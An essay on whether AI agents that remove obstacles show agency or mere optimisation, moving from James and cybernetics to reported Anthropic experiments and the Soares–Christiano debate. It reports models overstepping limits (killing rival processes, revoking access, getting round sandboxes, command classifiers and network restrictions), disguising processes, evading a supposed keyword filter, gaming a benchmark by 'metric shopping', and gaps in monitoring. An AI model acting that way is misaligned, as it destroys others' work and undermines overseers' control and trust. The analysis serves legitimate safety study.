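# When a software agent removes what stands in its way: evidence of agency, or only of optimisation?

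## The question and the terms it depends on

An AI agent, or software agent, is a program that carries out a task over many steps by acting on its surroundings, for example by running commands, editing files or sending messages. Some of these programs have shut down rival programs or removed files and rules that stood in the way of a task. People who study such behaviour disagree about whether it shows that the program is an agent in the philosopher's sense, one that acts with aims and intentions, or only that some process is steering towards a result. The disagreement is older than computers, as psychologists were already using obstacles to test for purpose in the nineteenth century.

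William James, in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890, reprinted 1918), explained the test with two comparisons. Iron filings fly straight towards a magnet, but if a card covers its poles, they press against the card and never move round its edge. Romeo also moves straight towards Juliet when the way is clear, but if a wall separates them, he climbs it or finds another route. Similarly, air bubbles rising through water lodge under an upturned jar, although a short dip towards the rim would free them, while a live frog under the same jar meets the glass and explores until it gets out under the rim. Romeo and the frog keep the same end and change their path when it is blocked, whereas the filings and bubbles follow a fixed path that reaches the magnet or the surface only if nothing happens to be in the way.

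In these examples, the lover and the filings behave alike as long as the way is clear, so an onlooker cannot tell whether an end guides the movement or merely comes last. The difference shows when an obstacle blocks the way. James concluded that pursuing future ends and choosing means to them is "the mark and criterion of the presence of mentality".

Physiologists of James's day applied the same test to frogs they had operated on, and it did not settle their argument. A headless frog with acid on its right knee wipes it off with its right foot. If that foot is cut off, the frog will often use the left one instead. Pflüger and Lewes took this as a sign of purpose, since a mere trigger for the right leg would keep moving the right stump and leave the left leg still. But James remarked that frogs with only a spinal cord left wiped with a regularity much like a jumping-jack's. He also saw that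 if the criterion is a suitable choice of means, reflexes meet it as well as deliberate acts do, and an outside observer may be unable to tell them apart. Some of his contemporaries inferred that feeling guides even the lowest reflexes, and others that it plays no part in producing even voluntary acts.

Biologists still use James's test. *Mind Everywhere* (Levin and Resnik, 2026) follows him in defining intelligence as the capacity to reach a goal by different means. The bottom of its scale requires only persistence, which means working towards the goal despite difficulties, and plasticity, which means being able to reach it from different starting points and being open to a change of goal. A thermostat meets this standard, unlike a piece of granite. *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization* (Bourrat and Barron, 2026) is more cautious, separating having a goal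 from acting as if one had it and warning that goal-based explanations, though shorter and easier to work with, can leave out critical details.

### Terms

One invented case can illustrate all the definitions. A company tells a software agent to publish the monthly sales report by nine in the morning. The figures are in a database that another program has locked by creating a small file, which blocks all other access until that program has finished.

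Agency is what makes something a doer of actions and not merely a place where events happen. In the example, the question of agency is whether the program published the report or whether publication just happened when the program ran. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Agency* defines an agent as a being with the capacity to act. It describes a very broad sense in which anything that brings about a change has agency, and the usual, much narrower sense in which only a being that acts intentionally does.

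Computer scientists have not agreed on a meaning either. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) notes that some approaches in artificial intelligence count a thermostat, or a robot vacuum cleaner that turns whenever it bumps into something, as an agent. The paper defends a stricter definition. Bent (2025), in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, compares competing industry definitions. The AI company Anthropic's definition covers systems in which a language model directs its own processes and tool use, while the software firm LangChain requires only that a language model decide an application's control flow. Bent proposes "agenticness" to describe how many agent-like features a program has, and leaves "agency" to philosophers. A program can therefore be called an "AI agent" whether or not it has agency.

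Optimisation is a process that reliably produces results ranking high on some ordering, from many starting points. For example, a scheduling program is optimising if it takes any staff timetable and keeps swapping shifts until the overtime bill stops falling. Systems theorists use "equifinality" to mean reaching the same result whatever the initial conditions, and *Goal Directedness, Chemical Organizations, and Cybernetic Mechanisms* contrasts this with a leaf that goes wherever the wind blows.

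A policy is the rule by which a system chooses an action in each situation. It can be written, such as "If a lock is more than an hour old, delete it", or learned, as in the trained network inside an AI agent. An assigned goal is a goal that a system pursues because its designers set it or an instruction specifies it, here publishing the report by nine. An instrumental step is something done only because it helps to reach a further goal, such as logging in to the database to get the figures.

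An obstacle is anything that lowers the chance of reaching the goal if it stays as it is. The lock is one. A rule against reading the data before ten o'clock would be another. Whether something is an obstacle depends on the goal: for the program that set the lock, the same file is a safeguard. Removal means changing or disabling the obstacle, and the agent would be doing that if it deleted the lock file or shut down the program that created it. It has at least four other courses open to it:

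- It can go round the obstacle, for instance by taking the figures from last night's backup copy.
- It can wait, and look every five minutes to see whether the lock has gone.
- It can ask the person in charge for permission to break the lock.
- It can give up and tell the company that the report will not appear.

Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, a theoretical paper without experiments, treats the choice among acting, asking, monitoring, deferring and deliberately refraining as one of the key problems of agency. Distinguishing removal from other responses also matters here because removal is neither necessary nor sufficient for passing James's test, which is whether the means vary while the end stays fixed. Romeo and the frog pass by going round their obstacles, and pulling the wall down would have been just one more means. A river that wears away a dam removes an obstacle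 but fails the test because it doesn't vary its means. Removal differs from the other responses mainly in its effect on somebody else, who loses a lock, a process or a rule that was there for a purpose.

### Three questions in one

Asking whether a program that removes an obstacle is an agent conflates three questions: whether the program pursues a goal at all, whether that goal is its own, and whether it removes the obstacle intentionally.

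James's test bears on the first. Suppose the software agent tries to delete the lock, turns to the backup when the deletion fails, and tries the lock another way when the backup proves out of date. By the standard of persistence and plasticity, it is pursuing the report. Even this answer depends on choices the observer makes. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) uses four conditions for agency: the system has a boundary, it is the source of its own actions, it has a goal, and it adapts its outputs to its inputs in pursuit of that goal. An observer can draw a thermostat's boundary in several places and describe its goal in several ways. The same holds for a program that runs on one company's model, inside another company's software, under a third company's instructions.

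Even if the program pursues the report, the goal may still belong entirely to the company. The system would have a goal of its own if it pursued that goal without instructions or against them, and nothing in the story so far suggests that the program would touch a lock if nobody had asked for a report. The philosopher Hugo Cossette-Lefebvre made this point about AI agents in general at a symposium in May 2026, saying that they interact and adapt but that someone else assigns their goals (summarised in Facal, 2026, *Comparative Perspectives on Agency*). Levin and Resnik, who use the word "agent" broadly, also treat choosing one's own goals as a separate capacity, far more demanding than anything a thermostat has.

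The question about intention is trickier, because an act can be intentional under one description and not under another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who turns on a light and thereby alerts a burglar. The person did both things, but only the first intentionally. Suppose the software agent runs short of disk space and deletes the largest folder it can find, which happens to hold a rival program's working files, and the rival crashes. If the agent did anything intentionally, it freed some space. Disabling the rival may have been unintentional, like alerting the burglar.

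On the conception of action that has been standard since the work of Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson in the 1950s and 1960s, an event is somebody's action only if it is intentional under some description or arose from an intentional action. A system without intentions would then perform no actions, however persistently it steered. Psychologists have a less demanding standard. According to Heyes and Dickinson, whose criteria *GOALIATH* discusses, behaviour is goal-directed action if there is evidence that the creature knows how the behaviour relates to the outcome and wants that outcome. Deleting the lock would meet this standard if we could show that the program has the information that deleting the file opens the database, and that it would leave the file alone if the report no longer mattered.

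Whether a goal is the agent's own is also a separate question from whether the agent removes an obstacle intentionally. A locksmith who drills out a lock for a customer does so intentionally, but the goal is the customer's. A bull running from a dog is pursuing its own goal when it flattens a fence by accident. Both pursue a goal, so knowing that a program pursues one doesn't settle whether the goal is its own or whether it removes obstacles intentionally.

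Jeff Sebo, another speaker at the May symposium, proposed replacing the single question with levels of agency. Minimal agency involves goal-directed behaviour and adaptive autonomy. Intentional agency adds beliefs, desires and intentions, and rational agency adds the ability to revise those beliefs and desires in the light of reasons. These levels differ from the three questions above because they grade capacities, regardless of who set the goal. But under both approaches, a system can have the lowest kind of agency and lack the rest.

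### What would count as evidence

Nobody observes agency directly, as Ferreira points out; people infer it from patterns of behaviour over time. Such an inference needs a rule for when an observation supports one hypothesis over another. The usual rule is comparative. An observation E favours hypothesis H₁ over hypothesis H₂ only if E is more probable when H₁ is true than when H₂ is true, and the likelihood ratio measures how strongly:

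likelihood ratio = P(E | H₁) / P(E | H₂)

Here P(E | H₁) means the probability of E given that H₁ is true. A ratio above 1 favours H₁ and a ratio below 1 favours H₂. If the ratio is 1, the observation favours neither, however striking it is.

Suppose a householder hears banging in the attic on a windy night and suspects either squirrels or a loose shutter. If each would make that noise on half of all windy nights, the ratio is 0.5 / 0.5 = 1, and the noise doesn't help the householder decide between them. On still nights, squirrels would be just as noisy, but a loose shutter would bang on perhaps one night in fifty, so the ratio would be 0.5 / 0.02 = 25 in favour of squirrels.

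A high likelihood does not make a hypothesis probable. The philosopher Elliott Sober, whom the blog post *probability of gremlins* (2008) quotes, imagines gremlins bowling in the attic. If they were there, a noise would be very likely, but hearing the noise is no reason to believe in gremlins. What the ratio measures is how far an observation should shift the odds that someone already gave to the two hypotheses:

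odds after the observation = odds before it × likelihood ratio

The same arithmetic applies to the lock. Let H₁ be the hypothesis that the program steers towards a published report, and H₂ the hypothesis that it runs a fixed script which deletes every lock it meets. Suppose the program deletes the lock. The probability of that is, say, 0.99 under H₂ but only 0.3 under H₁, because a program steering towards publication could also have waited or asked. The ratio is about 0.3, so the removal alone slightly favours the script. Now suppose the program meets a second lock, on a database that the report does not need, and leaves it alone. The probability of that is 0.9 under H₁ and 0.01 under H₂, which gives a ratio of 90. If the two observations are independent under each hypothesis, the ratios multiply to about 27 in favour of steering. The figures are invented, but the conclusion does not depend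 on them. The pattern of what the program removes and what it leaves in place is much stronger evidence than the removal alone.

The same pattern gives no evidence about whose goal it is. A program instructed to produce the report and one that has come to pursue reports on its own account would both delete the first lock and spare the second. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and it stays at 1 until someone sets up a case in which the instructions and the supposed private goal would lead to different actions.

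It is harder to establish where the probabilities come from. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Inductive Logic* describes likelihoodists, who hold that statisticians should only compare how strongly evidence supports competing hypotheses, and only where the likelihoods are completely objective. People in many sciences agree on the likelihoods, but where they don't, each likelihood depends on who assigns it. The hypothesis "the program intends to disable its rival" has this problem because it doesn't specify how often the rival will crash, and people who disagree about what an intention is will disagree about what it predicts.

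### Five views

Much of the disagreement over software that removes obstacles is of this kind, and there are five views. The first holds that wanting a result just means steering towards it past whatever obstacles appear, and makes no claim about feelings or inner states. The second is more sceptical. It accepts that the software steers this way but calls this optimisation, which can happen without an agent. The third holds that a system is an agent only if it has goals of its own, so a program carrying out an assigned task does not qualify, however resourceful it is. The fourth, from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, holds that a system is an agent if we can successfully predict what it will do by treating it as having beliefs and desires and acting rationally on them. The fifth, the causal view that Davidson's work made standard, holds that removing an obstacle is an action only if the right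 mental states, such as a desire, a belief or an intention, caused it in the right way.

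## Programs that remove rivals, by fixed rule and by improvised plan

Programs have been deleting other programs for more than fifty years. The early ones followed rules that a programmer had written, and hardly anyone thinks they had aims or intentions. In the recent cases that people argue about, an AI agent came up with the removal while working on something else, and nobody had written a rule for it. This section starts with the written rules because they show how much removal a system can do without any plan.

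### Removal by a written rule

In 1971 Bob Thomas, an engineer at the research firm BBN, wrote a program called Creeper. It moved from computer to computer across the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, and displayed a message on each machine daring people to catch it. His colleague Ray Tomlinson wrote a version that copied itself instead of moving, and then a second program called Reaper. Reaper travelled the same network and followed one fixed rule, which was to delete any copy of Creeper it found.

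The short accounts of Reaper give little detail about how it identified Creeper, but any program of this kind needs an identifying mark, such as a file name or a particular stretch of code. Reaper would have missed a version of Creeper rewritten without the mark, and would have deleted a harmless program that happened to carry it.

The out-of-memory killer in Linux, the operating system on most servers, has a more elaborate rule. Linux lets programs reserve more memory than the machine has, on the bet that they won't all use it at once. When the bet fails and Linux cannot free enough memory in other ways, the killer gives every process a score and ends the one that scores highest. Roughly:

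score = memory in use + (adjustment / 1000) × total memory

An administrator can set the adjustment from −1000, which exempts a process, to 1000. Suppose a machine with 16 gigabytes is running a database that uses 9 and a backup program that uses 5. With no adjustments, the killer ends the database. An adjustment of −500 lowers the database's score from 9 to 1, so the killer ends the backup program instead.

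The rule works as long as large processes cause the shortage. It can fail when a faulty program keeps starting small copies of itself. Each copy uses a few megabytes and gets a very low score, so the killer ends the database instead. New copies fill the freed memory, and the killer ends the backup program next. The rule can also fail when files that Linux stores in memory instead of on disk fill the memory. No process owns that memory, so the killer can end one process after another without removing the cause.

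Linux developers have dealt with some unforeseen cases by changing the rule. Sometimes the process that the killer picked could not exit because it was waiting for another process, which was itself waiting for memory. In 2016 the developers added a helper that takes back the chosen process's memory without waiting for it to exit. The means changed with the obstacle, as William James's test requires, but people made the change by editing the code. The killer does restore free memory from many different starting points, which by Levin and Resnik's lenient standard probably makes it goal-directed in the way a thermostat is, but it has no second method when ending processes doesn't help.

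### Three copies of one model on one server

The most systematic evidence of improvised removal is an experiment in *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems*, which Anthropic published on 13 August 2026. Anthropic ran three copies of the same language model at a time, each on its own virtual machine (a simulated computer). A fourth machine held the backend of a service (the part that runs on a server, out of users' sight), written in Python. Anthropic told each copy to move this backend to a different language. The published excerpts mention Rust, Go and TypeScript. At the start, none of the copies had any information about the others. Anthropic did 120 four-hour runs for each of several Claude models.

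The three assignments were incompatible, so each agent's progress hindered the other two. Anthropic reports that it consistently saw a "turf war". All the models quickly treated the others' interference as deliberate and began to sabotage one another while protecting their own work. They revoked one another's access to the shared machine, repeatedly ended one another's processes, and disguised some of what they were doing.

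An agent running the model Opus 4.8 wrote a script to repeatedly end rival processes and called it a "reaper". The script itself is as rigid as Tomlinson's program. But the agent wrote it for the occasion and anticipated a rival's likely countermeasures, and the Linux out-of-memory killer involves nothing similar. Anyone who saw only the script running would have classed it with the out-of-memory killer, so the evidence of improvisation has to come from how the agent's methods changed over a run.

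Anthropic sorted the runs by how they ended:

- Force: one agent locked the others out.
- Passivity: all but one of the agents refused to take any further part.
- Truce: all three agreed on a resolution, by standing down or in some other way.
- Not settled: the conflict was still going when the time ran out.

Of the 120 runs with Mythos 5, which Anthropic released to selected partners in June 2026, 98% ended in a truce. Most runs with the two oldest models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended by force or never settled, and dozens of conflicts remained unresolved. Most runs with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models settled within two hours.

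Chance is unlikely to explain a difference that large. If we treat the runs as independent, 118 truces in 120 gives a 95% confidence interval of about 94% to 99.5% for Mythos 5's truce rate in this set-up. The rate could differ with other tasks or instructions.

The 98% is a measure of how the runs ended, and a run could reach a truce after a good deal of sabotage, so it doesn't show that Mythos 5 agents rarely removed their rivals. In some runs with Mythos 5 and its predecessor Mythos Preview, one agent ended the conflict by force before the lockout was reversed and the three agents settled. Anthropic adds that these models often locked the others out before resolving anything, and that more capable models can take forceful action faster. In an excerpt about whether to cut off the other two agents, a Mythos Preview agent wrote that doing so could harm "real colleagues", but that an endless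 conflict would leave the service unusable.

In many of the runs that ended well, the agents left messages apologising for what they had done, deleted their hostile code, explained that their instructions conflicted, and asked for a human to step in, but only after they had tried to remove their rivals.

In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents settled the matter by agreeing to measure how well the backend performed in each language and to give the codebase to the winner. In its reasoning in one of these runs, the Rust agent looked for measures that would seem neutral to the others but would probably favour Rust, and warned itself not to be caught "metric shopping". When Rust won, the Go and TypeScript agents conceded and gave up the tasks their users had assigned, which makes it harder to say whose goal they were serving.

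These endings are strong evidence against the simple explanation that the models had picked up a fixed habit of stopping whatever interferes with them. A program with that habit would almost never restore a rival's access after winning, so each reversal is far more probable on nearly any other hypothesis. The same runs are also hard to explain if each agent steered only towards its assigned language. Such an agent might agree to a contest it expected to win, but it would have no reason to honour the result after losing.

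The truces are harder to interpret because all three agents in a run were copies of one model, and copies tend to do the same thing in the same situation. In an early version of another experiment in the same publication, 18 of 30 agents gave a new branch of their code exactly the same name. Agents also played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting against a cooperative partner but both lose if both defect. They all defected at the same moment, even though they could talk to one another. Three copies may agree on a truce easily because each proposes what the other two were about to propose. These runs don't show whether Mythos 5 would settle as readily with another company's model or with a person.

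Agents can also shut one another out without removing anything. Anthropic had agents manage job queues on a system with limited capacity and no means of coordinating. They soon flooded it with background programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. In one run the agents made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs. Each agent's jobs failed because of the others, and although no agent had to act against another, somebody who looked only at the failed jobs might suspect sabotage.

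### A conflict that nobody staged

Anthropic says it built the August experiment after seeing similar behaviour in real use. It had described a case of this kind in June, in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are one model with and without certain safeguards. A system card is the report on testing that a developer publishes with a new model.

Anthropic set Mythos 5 agents to work on mathematics problems. Because of a fault in the setup, several agents sometimes started in the same working directory, where they shared files, tools and a rate limit on an outside service. Many of them shut down the other agents' processes and tried to protect their own, in some cases by disguising them. Some wrote background scripts that kept shutting down duplicate processes.

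The agents here did not have conflicting assignments, since one agent's solution to a mathematics problem does not undo another's. As far as the card describes, they had only the shared equipment to compete for. So the August result does not depend on giving agents conflicting goals, because a shortage of equipment was enough, as a shortage of memory is for the out-of-memory killer.

Some of the agents also misread their situation. They inferred that an automatic filter was scanning their reasoning for forbidden keywords and shutting them down, so they changed their vocabulary to get past it. In fact, other agents were ending the processes. The Linux killer also goes wrong when a shortage has an unusual cause, but it does so by applying its usual rule where the rule doesn't fit. The Mythos 5 agents produced a new response that made sense only given their wrong explanation. People who think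 that agency requires something like beliefs will find this more interesting than the killing.

It is less clear how the agents themselves understood what they were doing. An engineer who finds unfamiliar copies of her program using up her quota may well assume they are left over from a crash and end them. If they were a colleague's, she has intentionally cleared what she took to be stray processes and unintentionally destroyed the colleague's work. The card's phrase "duplicate processes" fits a similar explanation for some of the scripts. That explanation fits less well once an agent starts disguising its own processes, since it would have little reason to hide them from leftovers.

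Anthropic says such conflicts are very rare and that it had observed this one instance. It found the case through automated monitoring, which covers most of its internal use of the model, including tests.

### Obstacles that were not rivals

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (7 April 2026), a risk report on Mythos Preview, states that the model occasionally ignores user instructions and common-sense norms to get past technical obstacles, even where this could do damage. Since these obstacles are not competitors, an agent's removal of rivals may not be just a response to competition.

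In one case in the report, Mythos Preview got past earlier versions of the barriers Anthropic uses for its most autonomous internal work. The company either confines the model to a sandbox, a closed-off environment, or screens its commands with a classifier that blocks risky ones. The actions the model took by getting past the barriers were benign. No rival was involved, and the barriers were obstacles only because they blocked ordinary work.

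According to Anthropic, this behaviour is typically consistent with the goal of doing the assigned task, and the company found no evidence linking it to a hidden goal. The model was usually open about what it did. It was dishonest about such actions, or tried to make them harder to notice, in fewer than two per million monitored responses.

The Mythos 5 card describes a similar case in more detail. During a test of its abilities, the model lacked permission to edit the files that its task required. It set up a workaround that would give it access the next time a more privileged program ran and then delete itself. Its reasoning included the question of whether a human reviewer would find this appropriate or alarming, and the conclusion that a reasonable operator would prefer a safe and open workaround to a failed task. It described the workaround in its final message to the user. It also left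 a note for later sessions to install the solution directly and remove the workaround if the files had become editable.

That note is better evidence than the workaround itself that the workaround was a means to an end. Someone who breaks a window only to get into his own house will leave the window alone if he finds his key. In the note, the workaround is likewise something to drop once the ordinary route is open. But the note records only an instruction, and the card doesn't describe a later session in which an agent followed it.

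Sometimes the model acknowledged in its reasoning that it was overstepping its limits. In another Mythos 5 case, the agent got round a restriction on network access after noting that this could count as evading security controls. Anthropic has little confidence that any leading model's written reasoning completely and accurately shows how it reasons, so such passages can't simply be treated as confessions. The passage shows that the system had the relevant information and acted anyway, but it is harder to establish whether the information played any part in the action.

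### What the record lacks

The August experiment varied the model and kept the conflict the same. Its published account describes no runs in which the agents knew of one another from the start, one user's instructions took priority, or a user withdrew the task halfway through. It also describes no run that included a program on the same machine that interfered with nobody's work. Such a run, like the second lock in the sales-report example, would help to show whether an agent was pursuing a goal or had a habit of clearing the machine.

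The Mythos 5 card contains a more controlled comparison. Anthropic (2026) collected transcripts in which Claude models had done something destructive without adequate permission, such as deleting files or altering a live database. It cut each transcript off just before the destructive act and had different models continue for up to eight actions in a partly simulated environment. Another Claude model judged the results without seeing the models' reasoning. Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview were destructive about equally often, and both more often than Opus 4.8, although Anthropic flagged only 1–2% of sessions. Because the situation was fixed, the differences must come from the models. But the obstacle again stayed the same throughout, so the test measures how often each model acts destructively, not what would make it stop.

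Training clearly affects how models treat rivals. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, recalls that Claude models in a simulated market lied, formed cartels and threatened rivals. Anthropic traced this to training for business and for resistance to hostile agents, and the behaviour disappeared when the company left that training out of Opus 4.8. Anthropic also changed Mythos Preview's training after early internal use, adding exercises that penalised destructive workarounds and the seizing of extra permissions. All the severe incidents it reports involved versions that predate its most effective changes. A difference between two models' truce rates may therefore reflect what their developer had recently trained them to avoid. Anthropic has not published a version of the August experiment that separates the effects of training from those of ability.

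All of these cases involve models from one developer. The break-in at the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 involved OpenAI's agents, but they were working together rather than fighting over a machine. Anderson complains that system cards contain almost no tests of several agents at once. This is slightly too strong, since the Mythos 5 card has a section on agents working in teams, though these tests appear under capabilities rather than alignment.

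Anthropic also chose which excerpts from the August runs outsiders can read, and the cases from internal use had passed through a filter before any person saw them. A Claude model first flags suspicious transcripts. A second stage discards about 95% of the flags from one of the two monitors, and researchers then read around 50 transcripts a week. Mythos Preview twice deleted large numbers of computing jobs on a shared cluster, inadvertently in Anthropic's view, but the second stage forwarded neither incident, probably because it was screening for more serious risks.

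The filter's bigger gap is that it misses cases where an agent meets a lock and waits or asks for permission. The agent does nothing suspicious, so the monitor has no reason to flag it. Anthropic can say that removals and workarounds are rare among all responses, but most responses involve no obstacle. To tell a steering process from a habit, it would help to know how often an agent removes an obstacle when it meets one, and how that rate changes when removal stops being useful, but monitoring that looks only for trouble cannot measure this.

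## The view that overcoming obstacles is what wanting amounts to

Some people would say that if Anthropic published figures on how an agent responds to obstacles, they would settle whether the agent wants anything. On their view, once we know how reliably a system gets past obstacles to a result, there is no further fact about whether it wants that result.

### Purpose as the correction of error

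*Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) proposed studying any object by its inputs and outputs, leaving its inner structure aside. According to Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the essay grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's attempt to build an anti-aircraft predictor, a device to forecast where an enemy plane would be when a shell arrived.

The essay calls behaviour purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to a goal. A goal is a final condition in which the object reaches "a definite correlation in time or in space" with another object or event. A roulette wheel has no such goal, and neither does a clock, although it serves its owner's purposes. A target-seeking torpedo does have a purpose of its own in this sense, because signals from the target keep correcting its course.

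Engineers call this kind of correction negative feedback: the distance still separating the system from its goal controls what it does next. In a simple case where each correction is k times the error,

error after a correction = (1 − k) × error before it

If each correction moves a torpedo by k times its distance off line, and k is 0.5, a torpedo that is 40 metres off line will be 20 metres off after one correction and 10 after two. If k is 2.5, it swings to 60 metres off on the other side, then 90 metres off on the first side, and misses. Rosenblueth and colleagues compared this overshooting to that of patients with cerebellar disease, whose hands swing more and more widely as they bring a glass of water to their lips. Both the torpedo and the patient's hand are aiming at something, even though they miss.

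The philosophers R. B. Braithwaite and Ernest Nagel made the idea less dependent on any one mechanism. Braithwaite defined a system's variancy as the set of circumstances in which it would reach its goal from a given starting state. Behaviour is plastic if the variancy has more than one member, so that the system can reach the goal by different routes. Nagel's criterion of persistence is that changes in the system compensate for disturbances that would otherwise carry it off course. He also required the disturbance and the compensation to be independent of each other. A marble in a bowl rolls back to the bottom from any side, but it fails this requirement because displacing the marble produces the force that returns it.

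We can compare programs by their variancy. In the sales-report example, a script that deletes lock files gets the report out only when a lock file is the problem. An agent that can also use the backup, wait or ask for help has greater variancy. Its variancy is the same whether it removes the lock or goes round it.

### Taylor's objections

Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, objected that on these definitions almost anything would count as purposeful. The 1943 essay treats any detectable change of an object relative to its surroundings as behaviour, so a still object among moving ones is behaving. The essay also leaves "correlation" undefined, and in ordinary usage two things are correlated if they stand in some mutual relation. On that reading, the skirting board is the goal of a clockwork car that runs across a room until the board stops it, because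 the car supplies its own energy and ends in a definite spatial relation to the board.

Requiring feedback would exclude the car, since no signal from the skirting board altered its course. But Rosenblueth and colleagues also counted some behaviour as purposeful even without feedback during the movement, such as a snake's strike at a frog, which is too fast to correct. Braithwaite's question separates the two cases better. The snake would have struck in another direction if the frog had been elsewhere, whereas the car would have run along the same line wherever the skirting board was.

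In *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, Rosenblueth and Wiener complained that Taylor objected to almost everything in their earlier essay. They defended analysing people and machines in the same way. If a car keeps following a man, they argued, we can describe its behaviour in the same terms whether a person or a mechanism is driving.

Taylor also raised the harder problem of goals that do not exist. Rosenblueth and colleagues held that a system must receive signals from its goal at some time if it is to attain it. Someone groping in the dark for matches that are not there receives no signals from any matches, and alchemists received none from the philosopher's stone, yet they all wanted something. Obstacles can also be nonexistent, as when the Mythos 5 agents changed their vocabulary to get past a keyword filter that was not there.

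One repair is to ask what the system would do if the goal did exist. The person in the dark would presumably stop searching on touching a box of matches. This doesn't help with impossible goals, such as squaring the circle with ruler and compass, because nobody can reach them in any circumstances, so the variancy is empty. Another repair is to say that the system represents the goal internally, but then we have to look inside the system, which the 1943 method was meant to avoid.

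A third option is to look at how the behaviour ends. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, require that an action start in relation to a goal, compensate for disturbances, and end in a meaningful way, such as by acknowledging success or coherently abandoning the attempt. By this standard, if a software agent searches the likely places for a missing file and then reports that the file is not there, that could show it was pursuing the file.

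### Soares's argument from long tasks

Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, gave the view a new use in November 2023. People had been asking why researchers who expected AI systems to behave like agents had not changed their minds, since language models did not seem to want much. Soares (2023), in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting*, replied that the models were also bad at long tasks, and that these were more or less the same fact. His argument has three steps:

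1. Long tasks, such as a large and novel engineering project, require bringing a complicated world into a particular state, and unforeseen obstacles come up on the way.
2. A system that took up a new target at every obstacle would not reliably reach the one it started with. A system that finishes such tasks must therefore steer back to the same target each time.
3. Steering back to the same target, despite many kinds of obstacle and from many starting points, is wanting "in the behaviorist sense".

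Soares concluded that it would be contradictory, or at least extremely surprising, for an AI to start succeeding at long tasks without also starting to want more things, in the sense of overcoming obstacles to get them.

He had defended the first step in an earlier discussion. Someone planning a series of biological experiments can't write down in advance what to do after every possible result, because there are far too many possibilities. Some results would also force the planner to rethink the whole problem. The planner must instead do an experiment, digest the result and choose the next step, so a reasoner has to keep running throughout.

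Suppose a task has 40 independent obstacles, each of which ends the attempt unless the system recovers. A system that recovers from 90% of obstacles will finish about 1.5% of such tasks (0.9⁴⁰), while one that recovers from 99% will finish about 67%. Regular success on long tasks is therefore good evidence of a very high recovery rate. It is weaker evidence of flexibility if the obstacles are all of a kind that somebody prepared for, as when an autopilot corrects for thousands of gusts on one flight.

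The third step is a definition, and Soares made no claim about how the system works inside or whether it resembles a person consumed by desire. He borrowed an example from Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's co-founder. Nobody would say that a blender wants to blend apples, but if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in, we might start to talk about its goals, even without a theory of how it works.

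Chess programs show why it matters which obstacles we include. Soares counted their ability to win however the opponent moves as a type of want-like behaviour. One reader replied that a chess program can't want to win, because it does nothing if somebody flips the board over or refuses to move its pieces. Both descriptions are accurate. The program's variancy, the range of obstacles it can overcome, includes every legal reply and hardly anything outside the game, so it is useful to ask what that range is for a given system. Soares regarded wanting as a matter of degree.

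Soares's definition counts a system as wanting an outcome only if it causes that outcome so, oddly, a system that tries stubbornly and always fails does not want anything. This makes competence part of wanting, which partly explains why Soares could call the link between them almost tautological. A definition based on persistent trying would fit ordinary speech better, but we would then have to establish the link by observation.

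### Christiano's objection: the target can change

The second step requires something to hold the target fixed, but this need not be the same thing that works out how to overcome the obstacles. In the discussion that followed the essay, Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, based his objection on this gap.

Suppose a language model is good at answering the question "How do I get X, given these obstacles?" Someone connects it to software that carries out its suggestions, and asks it again whenever a new obstacle appears. The combined system will often reach X, so by Soares's definition it wants X. The user can then change the system's goal by changing the instruction, which is called retargeting, and ask how to get Y. The model may be just as good at that and do nothing to protect X. If so, its skill is working out which actions lead to which results, and X was only what the user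 had asked about.

Christiano accepted that anyone may define "want" as Soares did, but he objected to using the word that way in arguments about danger, because those arguments depend on our being unable to control or test for what a system wants. A system that completes long tasks wants something in the behavioural sense by definition, but it does not follow that the system will undermine tests and safety measures. He called the move from the first claim to the second a sleight of hand.

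Christiano also thought the evidence was going against Soares, because language models were getting better at longer tasks without showing preferences that stayed the same across prompts. He asked Soares to name a task that no system could do until it wanted things. Soares had mentioned writing a long series of books with plenty of foreshadowing. Christiano pointed out that an author can decide what will happen, write it down, and use the note to keep the target fixed while writing towards it.

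Christiano also expected more capable systems to be more likely to want things, but for a different reason. A system that earns high reward across many situations in training may come to want the reward itself, or something that regularly accompanies it. If so, we can learn much more about what a system wants from what its training rewarded than from the length of the tasks it can finish.

Anthropic's August 2026 runs fit his account of retargeting quite well, since each copy of the model fought for the language in its own instructions. This doesn't suggest that the model had a standing preference for Rust. It could still have had a standing want to finish whatever task it was given, which would lead each copy to fight for its assigned language. Retargeting therefore counts against a fixed want for a particular outcome, but not against this more general want. Changing the instruction partway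 through a task can test how firmly a system holds to the old one.

### Kokotajlo's reply

Daniel Kokotajlo, then a researcher at OpenAI, agreed with Christiano that the danger depends largely on whether people can notice and control what an AI wants. But he saw no reason to define "want" so that it applies only when people can't. He thought a system that wants whatever it is prompted to want would be very safe and would still want things.

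Kokotajlo placed systems on a spectrum. A language model trained to follow instructions, inside a program that keeps it working on a task, is further along than the same model without that training or program. He read Soares as claiming only that ability at long tasks goes with wanting, not that the wanting is hidden or uncontrollable. He considered it a separate question whether people will be able to see and control the wants of future systems, and thought the answer depended heavily on whether the systems' written reasoning stays faithful to what they are doing.

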